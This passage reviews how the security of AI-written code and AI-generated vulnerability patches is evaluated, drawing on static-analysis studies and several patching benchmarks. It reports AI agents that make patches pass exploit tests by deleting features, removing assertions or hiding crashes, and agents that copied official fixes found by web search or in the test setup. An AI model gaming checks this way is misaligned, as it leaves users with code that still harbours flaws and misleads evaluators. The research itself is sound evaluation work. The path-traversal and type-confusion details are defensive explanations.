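An early and much-cited estimate of how often AI-generated code is insecure came from static analysis and manual review, not from running exploits. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then in technical preview. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a particular weakness, and asked Copilot for 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 valid programs contained the weakness.

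CodeQL evaluated most of the programs, and the researchers evaluated the rest by hand. Both checked each program only for the weakness that its task was designed to provoke, and neither tested whether the program worked or could be exploited. The researchers also gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt, so they counted a program as not vulnerable if the completion built an SQL command unsafely but stopped before using it.

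The 40% is an average over three different experiments, so it depends on the mix of tasks. The rate was 44% for 1,084 programs covering 18 common types of weakness, 37% for 407 programs based on variations of one SQL injection task, and 28% for 198 hardware designs.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

Bhatt and colleagues tested the Insecure Code Detector on 50 model-written completions per language, which they labelled by hand. The detector flagged 79% of the insecure completions (its recall), and 96% of the completions it flagged were insecure (its precision). On average, it flagged 30% of the completions from seven models. If the same error rates held throughout, about 36% of those completions were insecure (0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79).

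That recall is probably too high for generated code in general, because Bhatt and colleagues also used the detector to create the tasks. They searched open-source code for passages that matched the detector's patterns, so the tasks could not have come from types of flaws it has no pattern for.

CodeQL missed far more on SecurityEval, a set of 130 samples covering 75 types of weakness. Siddiq and Santos (2022) used the set to test Copilot in *SecurityEval Dataset*. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the target weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's programs, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. That is 24 programs against 96, so CodeQL caught at most a quarter of those that manual inspection found.

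In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked by hand a small sample of Python programs written by Mistral-7B, which they had trained to write more secure code. They compared their verdicts with those of three static analysers and two language models, and found both false alarms and missed flaws. The paper gives the sample size as 44, but the published counts add up to 42, of which 21 were vulnerable.

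| Detector | Vulnerable programs flagged | False alarms among the other 21 | Vulnerable among programs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 | 19 of 40 |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 | 12 of 27 |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 | 18 of 37 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 of 21 | 18 | 1 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 of 21 | 21 | It flagged every program |

In this sample, programs that CodeQL did not flag were almost as likely to be vulnerable (48%) as programs overall (50%). Llama caught every vulnerable program only because it flagged every program.

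Some of the "missed" flaws are debatable. In another part of the study, Dai and colleagues fault CodeQL for not flagging a function that runs a shell script supplied by its caller. But the task was to run that script, so any working solution would run it, and the danger depends on who can choose the script. The function also contains no web request or other outside source for a data-flow query to start from. The lack of such a source may explain many of CodeQL's missing alerts on isolated functions.

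### Gains that disappeared

The study mainly aimed to test methods for making models write more secure code. Most earlier evaluations had judged security with CodeQL alone. Dai and colleagues ran functional tests and all three analysers on the same programs, and counted a program as secure only if no analyser raised an alert.

The researchers compared four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder train a model on secure and vulnerable code. CodeGuard+ adds security advice to the prompt and steers the model's choice of words as it writes. PromSec scans each program with an analyser such as Bandit and revises the prompt until the alerts stop. The researchers used 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems, and 1,201 from an extended version of SecCodePLT, a security benchmark. They tested five open models, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which they could test only with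 PromSec.

CodeQL rated almost all the programs secure, with or without the methods, but the other analysers rated fewer of them secure. After Qwen2.5-Coder was trained with SafeCoder, for instance, CodeQL rated 98.8% of its BigCodeBench programs secure, compared with 74.8% for Bandit and 65.4% for Bearer.

PromSec's results with GPT-3.5 Turbo on BigCodeBench show how a security gain can hide a loss:

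| Measure | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No alert from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No alert from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| No alert from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Functional-and-secure rate | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Bearer and Bandit each rated about nine percentage points more of the programs secure, but the number of programs that were both rated secure and worked fell by about a quarter. For the open models on BigCodeBench, only CodeGuard+ clearly raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure, and it did so only for CodeLlama and Mistral. CodeGuard+ had an advantage because the researchers chose its security advice after seeing which alerts the original model's programs had triggered.

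The methods often eliminated an alert by removing the risky code. Dai and colleagues examined the 183 cases across the four methods in which DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but triggered an alert, and the modified program triggered no alert but no longer worked. In 143 of them (78%), the modified program lacked the risky code. One contained only the imports and the function's opening line. In another eight cases, the modified program was still vulnerable and the analysers had missed the flaw.

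Removing risky code explains only part of the damage. Each method also broke between 28% and 70% of the DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked and triggered no alert, and PromSec broke the most.

Most of these models were small even by the standards of early 2025, so the size of the losses is a poor guide to current systems. The measurement is flawed for any model, because a static analyser reports no problems in an empty function.

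### What an analyser can check without an exploit

An exploit test requires a program that runs and someone who can write the attack. Most of PatchEval's vulnerabilities have no working exploit test. A static analyser can still examine the code without one, although it may have no rule for the flaw.

Static analysis also covers code that the known exploit never reaches. Suppose the web application has a preview page with its own call to `open`. An exploit for the download page would not run that code, but the query for path traversal would report both pages. If a patch fixed only the download page, the alert for the preview page would remain.

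Some weaknesses involve no faulty behavior for an exploit to trigger. In one SecurityEval sample, Siddiq and Santos show a function that connects to a MySQL database using a username and password written in the code. The connection works and no input makes the function misbehave, but anyone who can read the source code can also read the password. In the study by Pearce and colleagues, CodeQL found hard-coded credentials in 23 of the 65 programs that Copilot wrote for three such tasks.

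Weak password hashing is also hard to expose by attacking a running program. Users can log in normally, and the weakness matters only after someone steals the stored hashes and starts guessing the passwords. Copilot wrote 61 programs for tasks involving stored passwords, and 40 of them protected the passwords inadequately, often with the outdated MD5 algorithm. Pearce and colleagues found these by reading the code, but a rule that flags MD5 in password-handling code could have caught many of them.

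### When an alert and an exploit disagree

If an exploit succeeds and the analyser raises no alert, the program is vulnerable. The analyser may lack a suitable rule, or it may have failed to follow the data from the source to the sink.

An alert is harder to interpret when the exploit fails. The patch may have blocked only that exploit, as with the patch that deletes `../` once. In that case, the route in the alert helps an evaluator find a better attack. The route includes the line that deletes `../`, and the evaluator can work out from that line what string would leave a new `../` behind.

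The alert may also be false because the analyser does not recognise the defence. Suppose the patched program opens a file only if its name is on a fixed list of public documents. An attacker can no longer reach the account list, but the simplified query would still raise an alert because it recognises only a prefix check as a barrier. Chen and colleagues also found that false alarms were common among the SecureVibeBench programs they checked by hand.

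In other cases the weakness is real, but an attacker may be unable to use it. In three of Pearce and colleagues' C tasks, 58 of Copilot's 66 programs used memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded. Such a program crashes only if the allocation fails, so an exploit test would fail unless the attacker could make the system run out of memory. Adding the check is still sensible, but these programs should not count as exploitable without evidence that an attacker can cause the crash.

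Patir and colleagues describe a static verdict as a property of the checker and a passed exploit test as a property of the code. This fairly summarizes why an exploit is stronger evidence that a flaw exists than a static alert is, but a failed exploit cannot prove that an alert on another route is false.

The absence of an alert is useful evidence that a patch works only if the same rule flagged the unpatched program. Otherwise, a patch that changes nothing would get the same result. Evaluators should therefore run the analyser on the vulnerable version first, find the alert for the known flaw, and check whether the patch removes it. The alert can still disappear while the flaw remains, as it would with the path check that lacks `os.sep`.

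## Is a vulnerability gone once the known exploit fails?

A vulnerability can remain after the known exploit fails. In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library used by build tools in the Maven ecosystem, patched a flaw in how it unpacks archives. The patch stopped the reported exploit, but a slightly different one worked until 2025.

An archive bundles many files, each stored under a name. The library's `extractFile` function added that name to the path of the target folder and wrote the file to the resulting path without checking where it led. A file stored as `../escape.txt` therefore landed one level above the target folder. Security researchers call this kind of path traversal "zip slip".

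As Iranmanesh and colleagues explain, the 2016 fix compared the two paths as text. In simplified form:

```java
if (!file.getAbsolutePath().startsWith(dir.getAbsolutePath()))
    throw new IOException("outside the target folder");
```

This check has the same gap as the download function's path check without `os.sep`. If the target folder is `/tmp/x/target`, it also accepts files in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL`. The 2025 fix resolves both paths fully and adds the missing separator:

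```java
if (!filePath.startsWith(dirPath + File.separator)
        && !filePath.equals(dirPath))
    throw new IOException("outside the target folder");
```

| Name in the archive | Where the file would go | Before 2016 | 2016 fix | 2025 fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readme.txt` | `/tmp/x/target/readme.txt` | written | written | written |
| `../escape.txt` | `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | **written** | refused | refused |
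| `../target_EVIL/f` | `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | **written** | **written** | refused |

A functional test suite that includes the reported exploit in the second row rejects the unpatched library, but it still cannot distinguish the incomplete fix from the complete one.

The remaining gap was narrower than the original flaw, because an attacker had to know the target folder's name and could reach only paths that began with it. It still received its own CVE in March 2026. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), it allows an attacker to run arbitrary code. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-67030* (2026).

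### Variants of one exploit

Some benchmarks accept any patch that stops a single exploit, and the best agents now pass almost all of their tasks. In 2025, agents solved at most 34.0% of the 300 patching tasks in one such benchmark, *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues). A year later, *PatchBench* reported that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on the same benchmark.

To measure how many such patches would block other exploits, the team created 213 new tasks from past vulnerabilities in 32 C and C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, one exploit, the sanitizer's report and the tools to build and run the program. Agents had no web access, and the spending limit was $5 per task for all but one system, which had a $20 limit.

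The researchers generated more exploits with two fuzzers, running each for ten minutes per task. The first followed the original exploit's path through the program up to a certain branch, then took a different route. It found a median of 33 new exploits per vulnerability. The second explored the program more freely and found a median of 4.

The researchers counted a new input as a variant of the exploit only if it crashed the vulnerable program but not a reference version they had repaired and checked by hand. This rule excludes crashes from unrelated bugs that remain in the reference version. The researchers used inputs that crashed neither version to test whether a patched program produced the same output as the reference version. The patched program also had to pass the project's unit tests.

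The table gives the results for seven of the 11 agents and the average for all 11. Atlantis and RoboDuck are specialised repair systems from a US government competition.

| Agent | Stopped the original exploit | Stopped all variants | Also preserved behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
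| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The fall from 83.1% to 45.3% includes both patches that were still exploitable and patches that failed a check on the program's behaviour. Of Codex's 213 patches, 207 stopped the original exploit. Of those, 33 crashed on a variant, so the vulnerability was still there, 48 stopped every variant but failed a behaviour check, and 126 passed everything. So 16% (33 of 207) of the patches that seemed to work were demonstrably still exploitable, while 39% failed at least one check. Across the 11 agents, the share still exploitable ranged from 14% to 27%.

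The two kinds of failure overlap somewhat. On average, 4.3% of patches failed one behavioural check, which looks for new memory errors on harmless inputs. The researchers also read the 18 Codex patches that failed only because their output differed from the reference version's. They concluded that none had fixed the vulnerability, although no variant had crashed the patched programs.

These rates are probably too high for memory errors in general. *PatchBench* includes only vulnerabilities that the maintainers fixed in functions outside the crash's stack trace, so an agent that looks only where the program crashed will tend to patch the wrong place. Only 92 of the 300 older tasks had fixes outside the stack trace.

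Wang and colleagues, who developed a repair agent called Kumushi, did not select for such cases. They tested patches for 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities and fuzzed each patch for 12 hours instead of 20 minutes. Codex with the older model GPT-5.2 produced 174 patches that stopped the original exploit and passed the project's tests, but variants of the exploit defeated 21 of them (12%). The newer model's rate on the harder tasks was 16%, despite the much shorter search.

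### A check where the program crashes

CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, shows how a patch can stop a crash without correcting its cause. mruby's compiler translates Ruby programs into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out.

The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how to pass arguments to a function. With up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. With 15 or more, it should pack them into an array and put the array in one slot. In an assignment to part of a string, the assigned value takes up one argument and any keyword arguments take up another. The compiler should therefore start packing at 13 ordinary arguments if there are keyword arguments, and at 14 if there are none. The code contained both numbers but checked the wrong one:

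```c
/* compiler, simplified */
limit = has_keywords ? 13 : 14;
if (ordinary_args >= 14)        /* should be: >= limit */
    pack_into_array();

/* virtual machine, simplified */
if (total_args >= 15)
    args = read_array(slot[0]);
```

With 13 ordinary arguments and keyword arguments, the total is 15, but the compiler does not pack them into an array. The virtual machine treats the ordinary value in the first slot as the address of an array and reads memory that it should not.

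The maintainers corrected the number in the compiler. An agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first slot contains an array. This stops the reported exploit, but other routines that read arguments have no such check. A similar assignment to part of a Ruby array, instead of a string, still reads outside the permitted memory.

The new check also wrongly succeeds if the first of the 15 arguments is an array. The virtual machine then treats the contents of that array as the complete list of arguments, and the program continues with the wrong data without crashing.

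Adding a local check near the reported crash was the most common failure among the Codex patches that stopped the original exploit, accounting for 41 of the 81 that later failed. In one task from rdkit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged a buffer just before the overflow, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays. Variants defeated only 33 Codex patches in total, so at least 8 of these 41 must have blocked every variant and failed only on behaviour.

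The team found three other patterns, which mainly damage behaviour:

- **Changing the wrong code.** Claude Code rewrote a loop in assimp, a library for loading 3D models. The overflow stopped, but the library returned a different number of faces for the model.
- **Deleting the feature.** An agent called Buttercup prevented an overflow in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, by removing the code that extracts information about encrypted connections.
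- **Rejecting too much.** Some patches added a condition that blocked the exploit along with valid input. This was less common, because agents usually made their checks too narrow.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's overall success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

### Patches that resemble the maintainers' own

Memorised fixes may also raise scores on older benchmarks. Testing with more exploits does not solve this problem, because a copy of the maintainers' fix usually stops variants as well as the original exploit.

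The *PatchBench* team measured how closely patches resembled the maintainers' fixes. Their score runs from 0 to 1:

similarity = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

T is the overlap in the text of the changed lines, and K is the same overlap with more weight on the language's keywords. S measures how closely the surrounding code matches in structure, and D measures how closely it matches in data flow. The score ignores comments and the wording of messages, so small differences in text don't hide a copied fix. The team treated a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75. On 100 patches that three researchers had labelled by hand, this threshold produced no false positives.

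On the 300 older tasks, models exceeded the threshold in 11% of cases on average when they received only the vulnerable code, and in 25% when they worked as agents with access to the whole project.

However, similarity does not prove memorization. An agent can run the program and read more of the code, so it may find the right fix more often. If a bounds check is missing, two competent programmers may well add the same line in the same place.

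For the 213 new tasks, the researchers moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so the old fix no longer applied. At most 1.4% of the patches from three agents exceeded the threshold. One would expect this if memory had been important before, but the new tasks were also harder. About 40% of the patches scored zero, because they changed entirely different parts of the program from the reference repair.

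### Attacking each new patch

A fuzzer produces many inputs that resemble the original exploit, but none of them is a response to the patch. A real attacker can read the patch and look for what it misses. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a repair system, P2Patch, that works this way:

1. An attacking agent receives the type of weakness and its location in the code. It writes an exploit that works on the vulnerable program.
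2. A patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent studies the patched program and tries to write a different exploit for the same vulnerability.
4. If the new exploit works, the patching agent has to block it too, and the attacker tries again. There are at most four rounds of attack.
5. The system then replays the earlier exploits and checks that the patch has not broken the program's existing behaviour.

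A separate program judges whether each agent has succeeded by running each exploit and recording it as working, blocked or inconclusive. A failed build counts as inconclusive, so a patch that breaks the build isn't counted as blocking the exploit. The system also undoes any changes the attacker makes to the program or the patcher makes to the exploits. Otherwise the attacker could weaken the program, and the patcher could delete the exploit instead of fixing the flaw.

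The system was tested on 101 CVEs, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. A system that stopped at the first failed exploit would have treated those patches as secure.

The attacker kept finding exploits through further rounds of patching. Of the 41 patches that had to be repaired again, it defeated 15 after that repair, 8 of those 15 after another, and 4 of those 8 in the last round. The final groups are small, but the success rate shows no sign of falling. With three other models, the attacker found a new exploit in 31% to 47% of runs.

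Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% figure an upper bound on truly distinct exploits, because some may be the same attack in a new encoding. The system checks that each new exploit works and does not merely repeat an earlier command, but it relies on the agent's instructions to ensure that the attack is really different. The figure also describes patches that had blocked an exploit but had not yet been checked for broken behaviour, so some of them might have failed the project's functional tests.

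### Exploits that the patcher never sees

The exploits from the loop cannot show how good the final patch is, because the patcher had to keep working until those exploits failed. The researchers therefore wrote 390 held-out exploits by hand and ran them only after the repair was finished. The maintainers' official fix blocks 324 of them, including at least one for each CVE. The other 66, spread over 40 CVEs, work both before and after it is applied.

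To measure the benefit of the attacks, the researchers compared P2Patch with a single attempt by the same model, which received the same report but no exploit. They calculated the share of held-out exploits that each patch blocked and averaged it over the CVEs, counting a CVE without an accepted patch as zero. On exploits that the official fix blocks, the average was 78.1% for the single attempt and 84.7% for P2Patch. On exploits that the official fix leaves open, it was 42.1% for the single attempt and 62.5% for P2Patch. The mean cost per vulnerability was $0.45 for the single attempt and $2.09 for P2Patch.

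P2Patch's improvement on the first group came from 17 CVEs, while it did worse on 3 and equally well on 81. Even after the attacks, 22 of its 98 accepted patches failed to stop at least one held-out exploit that the official fix blocks.

Most of the gain came from attacking the patch. A version of the system that stopped after blocking the first exploit averaged 80.9%, 2.7 percentage points above the single attempt, and that difference could be due to chance. Attacking the patch added another 3.8 points and did not lower the score for any CVE.

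In one case, giving the model the first exploit made its patch worse. CVE-2018-17297 is another zip slip flaw, in the Java library Hutool. The model blocked four of the five held-out exploits when it had nothing to start from, but when it was given an exploit, it concentrated on the route that exploit used and blocked only one of the five. The attacking agent then failed to find any of the open routes, so the model never widened the patch.

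Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested patches that three published repair systems produced for the C and C++ vulnerabilities, using the same model throughout. These systems had checked their own patches mainly by whether a known crash still occurred. The table includes only vulnerabilities for which a system produced a patch, and only exploits that the official fix blocks.

| System | Patches tested | Stopped every held-out exploit | Stopped some | Stopped none |
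|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopRepair | 29 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| SAN2PATCH | 28 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| PatchAgent | 16 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Single attempt | 41 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| P2Patch | 39 | 34 | 5 | 0 |

About two thirds of LoopRepair's patches left at least one held-out exploit working, although each had passed LoopRepair's own check against a crashing input. A patch can therefore pass a system's own validation and still allow an attack that the maintainers' fix blocks. The table is not a ranking, because the systems did not all repair the same vulnerabilities or start with the same information.

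### Which exploits count as the same vulnerability?

The 66 exploits that also defeat the official fix are harder to interpret. The maintainers may have overlooked part of the vulnerability, or the exploits may involve behaviour that the maintainers never considered part of it. In the second case, a patch can fix the reported flaw without stopping these exploits.

Iranmanesh and colleagues compared the exploits with each project's history and could confidently establish the status of 23 gaps. Maintainers later closed 14 of these, a median of just over two years after the original fix. For 12 of the 14, the later change or its linked issue described the same defect. The other 9 of the 23 gaps were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them to the projects.

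The plexus-utils gap is among the 14, so calling it part of the original vulnerability is reasonable. The case is weaker for several of the others, which involve a library function or command-line tool whose input an attacker may not be able to control in a real application. It is also unclear whether the loop's own exploits target the original vulnerability, because the system never runs them against the official fix.

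### When the attacker finds nothing

A failed search for a new exploit is some evidence that a patch is complete, but how strong that evidence is depends on the search. Suppose a patch leaves 2% of all possible variants working. If a tester tries 37 independently chosen variants, the chance of missing every working one is 0.98³⁷, or about 47%. Fuzzed variants provide weaker evidence because many come from small changes to the same input and follow nearly the same code path.

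An intelligent attacker can also miss obvious exploits. P2Patch's attacker found no way past the first patch for CVE-2018-12036 in DependencyCheck, a tool that looks for vulnerable libraries, but four of the six held-out exploits for that CVE still worked.

Manual review found more incomplete fixes among patches that had passed every automated check. *PatchBench* classifies 7.1% of such patches from Codex as leaving the root cause partly unfixed. Wang and colleagues had three security researchers review the 153 Codex patches that survived 12 hours of fuzzing. For 34 of them (22%), at least two reviewers judged that the patch fixed only the symptom.

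A symptom fix may block every route an attacker could use, so we cannot conclude from these figures that 22% of the programs were still vulnerable.

### How often people's fixes are incomplete

The survey by Li, Shezan and colleagues cites findings that 7% of security patches are incomplete and another 5% introduce a new vulnerability. Both figures come from Li and Paxson's *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), which examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects.

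This 7% and the 41% from P2Patch don't show that people are six times as reliable, because an incomplete fix usually becomes visible in a project's history only when somebody notices the gap and repairs or reports it. In 2017, for example, nothing in the history of plexus-utils would have shown that its fix from the year before was incomplete. P2Patch, by contrast, set an agent to attack every patch immediately.

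The patches were also at different stages. Maintainers had already published the human fixes, often after review, while the 41% figure is for an agent's first version. A developer's first draft might do no better. The vulnerabilities differed too, most obviously in *PatchBench*, where the fix was always somewhere other than the crash site.

Human fixes look much less complete when somebody attacks them. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested 101 official fixes, and 40 left at least one of the researchers' exploits working. Some of those exploits may fall outside the reported vulnerability, and the 101 CVEs are not a random sample, so 40% is not a general error rate either. But the 7% is likely an underestimate if many gaps remain unnoticed for years.

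Adding the two groups of exploits together gives a rough comparison between the official fixes and the models. The official fixes blocked 324 of the 390 held-out exploits (83%), P2Patch blocked 300 (77%), and the single attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 257 (66%). The comparison somewhat favours the maintainers, because the researchers kept a CVE only if its official fix blocked at least one exploit. All three percentages also depend on how many exploits of each kind the researchers chose to write.

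People and agents seem to make some of the same mistakes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found three common causes of incomplete fixes. Developers were misled by the superficial signs of a crash, overlooked similar modules that needed the same change, or introduced a new error with the fix. The agent's patch for mruby made the first two mistakes, because it added a check where the program crashed and left similar routines unprotected.

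Even a commit that a dataset records as the official fix may not repair the vulnerability. *PatchBench* reports such a case in Skia, a graphics library. The recorded commit changed how the test program interprets its input, so the known exploit file no longer triggered the overflow, but the faulty code was still there.

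## Can a patch stop the exploit by breaking the program?

Yes, and the project's existing tests often miss the damage. A patch judged mainly by whether the exploit fails can pass by deleting the feature, rejecting valid input or hiding the crash. In one study of 2,952 patches that had stopped an exploit and passed the existing tests, 42.3% failed a test that the maintainers had written for their own fix. In *PatchBench*, too, checks on the program's behaviour rejected more of Codex's patches than new exploits did.

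### PHP's range() function

In PHP, `range(1, 4)` returns the numbers from 1 to 4, and `range('a', 'd')` returns four letters. If one endpoint is a number and the other a string, the function must convert the string to a number and return numbers, according to PHP's documentation.

Some of these mixed calls used to crash PHP. The faulty code, simplified, was:

```c
/* type codes: float = 5, string = 6, array = 7 */
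if (start_type >= 6 || end_type >= 6) {
    if (start_type + end_type < 12)
        goto numbers;
    return letters(start, end);   /* reads both endpoints as strings */
}
numbers:
    return number_list(start, end);
```

The sum is meant to detect calls in which at least one endpoint is not a string. Two strings add up to 12, so a smaller total must include a number. But a 5 and a 7 also add up to 12. In that case the function treats the bits of a floating-point number as the address of a string, an error called type confusion, and PHP crashes.

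Yu, Shi and colleagues (*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, 2026) and Le and colleagues both use this bug to explain their work and describe the value with code 7 as an array. However, the maintainers give `range(9.9, '0')` in their test as the call that crashed, so PHP evidently also assigns code 7 to a one-digit string.

The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct question about each endpoint:

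```c
    if (start_type < 6 || end_type < 6)
        goto numbers;
```

A generated patch kept the faulty sum and added a check just before the function reads the strings:

```c
    if (!is_string(start) || !is_string(end))
        throw_error("must be a string");
```

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The generated patch removes the vulnerability because the function can no longer read a number as a string, but it also violates the specification. The call `range(9.9, '0')` returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, with the maintainers' patch, but throws an error with the generated one. The error ends the script unless the code handles it.

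The maintainers added a test that runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the output with those ten numbers, and the generated patch fails it.

The patch does little damage, since the affected calls had never worked in the vulnerable version. Most website owners would prefer an error in a few unusual calls to a memory flaw. Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the exploit but breaks part of the feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and masks the vulnerability, but that is too harsh for this patch. The description better fits a patch that hides a crash without fixing its cause.

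### 2,952 patches and the maintainers' tests

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, Python and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Each case has a PoC, the project's existing tests and the maintainers' test for the fix. The researchers ran each of three repair systems with two models and gave every combination five attempts per vulnerability, or 6,270 in total.

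| System and model | Stopped the PoC and passed existing tests | Of those, failed the maintainers' fix test |
|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 (40.1%) |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 (41.7%) |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 (49.8%) |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 (48.2%) |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 (32.3%) |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 (42.0%) |
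| Total | 2,952 | 1,250 (42.3%) |

All 1,250 patches had stopped the PoC, and the researchers did not try other exploits on them, so the 42.3% does not measure how many patches were exploitable. Some may still be vulnerable, but many, like the patch for `range()`, probably fixed the vulnerability and changed something else in the program.

Yu and colleagues compared each failed patch with the maintainers' version and sorted the failures by reason. The largest group, 680 patches (54.4%), changed the right part of the code but violated the program's specification, as the patch for `range()` did.

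Another 515 (41.2%) had what the researchers call an incorrect root cause, meaning the patch changed a different function from the one the maintainers changed. One case comes from Python's `ast` module, which represents programs as trees of objects. Every class of object in the module must have a list of field names. If a script deleted that list and then created an object, Python crashed when it tried to search the missing list. The maintainers changed Python to require the list when it creates the object. The generated patch instead checked for a missing list in the general search function where the crash occurred. That stops the reported crash, but nobody tested whether the missing list could cause problems elsewhere.

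The remaining 55 patches (4.4%) were in the right place and followed the specification, but were badly written. At least one of these might leave a vulnerability open. It was meant to detect an integer overflow in LLVM by adding two numbers and checking whether the result was too small. In C++, the result of such an overflow is undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check. The patch could therefore work in one build and fail in another.

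Some patches that passed the maintainers' test still had problems. The researchers reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed and judged 1,266 of them (74.4%) equivalent to the developers' fix. A patch counted as equivalent if it changed the same function, used the same logic without side effects, and needed no more time or memory. Another 208 worked but were harder to understand or maintain, and 56 were less efficient.

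The other 172 (10.1%) bypassed a check. Some made a buffer far larger than necessary without fixing the faulty calculation of its size. Others removed an assertion, a line that deliberately stops the program when something happens that the developers thought impossible. If an attacker can trigger the assertion, removing it stops the crash, but the program then continues in a state its developers never planned for, which could be more dangerous than stopping.

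Yu and colleagues consider these 172 patches incorrect even though they passed every test. Adding them to the 1,250 failures would raise the share of faulty patches from 42% to 48%.

### The Northwestern study

Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, found a similar gap with newer models and in more languages. They tested three Claude models on 112 bugs from 84 projects. Of these bugs, 25 were in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. All three models ran in the coding agent OpenCode.

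| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed the maintainers' fix test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of the three, 101 patches stopped the crash and 33 of those failed the maintainers' test. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they did little to separate good patches from bad ones.

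In Le and colleagues' data, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose by about 12 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, while the share that passed the maintainers' test rose by 17. These figures do not support their conclusion that models are getting better at stopping crashes much faster than at satisfying maintainers. A third of the patches that stop the crash still fail the maintainers' test, down from 44%.

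Another experiment shows that focusing on the exploit can widen the gap between stopping it and passing the maintainers' test. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 on the 62 Go bugs with and without a readable Go program that triggered each bug. With the program, the number of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the maintainers' test rose only from 26 to 30. Among the patches that stopped the exploit, the share that failed the maintainers' test therefore rose from about 40% to 49%.

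### Agents that found the official fix

A patch can also pass the maintainers' test because the agent has copied the maintainers' fix. Le and colleagues describe three such cases, all with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These cases come from separate case studies, so they did not inflate the figures in the table.

In one case, the agent was repairing a Go library for the xz compression format with access to web search, which it has by default. After reading the bug report, it made four web requests, the last of which retrieved the official fix. It then wrote a similar patch and cited the page. The patch passed both the exploit test and the maintainers' test.

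Another agent was repairing bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, and had the project's full version history. The bug report mentioned that an earlier bug had returned, so the agent looked up the earlier fix and followed it almost line for line. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would reasonably do the same. But a benchmark that includes this history measures something different from the ability to repair a new vulnerability.

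The third case came from a mistake in the test setup. The researchers had told the agent to look for build instructions in a folder that also contained the official patch for the PHP bug it was working on. The agent opened the configuration file, which gave the patch's location, and then made the same edits as the official patch.

### Comparing two programs on harmless inputs

The test that maintainers write for a fix covers only a few inputs. Differential checking can cover many more by running two versions of a program on the same harmless inputs and looking for differences. The result depends on which version serves as the standard.

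Meta's AutoPatchBench compares the program containing a generated patch with the version repaired by its maintainers. The benchmark has 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities that Google's OSS-Fuzz project found by fuzzing. A debugger pauses both versions at the same point, shortly after the patched functions have finished, and compares the values of their variables. It runs each input three times to exclude values that change between runs.

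Meta tested several models on the 113 simpler vulnerabilities, and they produced patches that compiled and stopped the crash for about 60% of them. After ten minutes of fuzzing and the comparison with the official version, only 5% to 11% of the vulnerabilities still had an accepted patch. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the number of vulnerabilities with an accepted patch fell from 69 to 6. These rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the software around them could change only one function.

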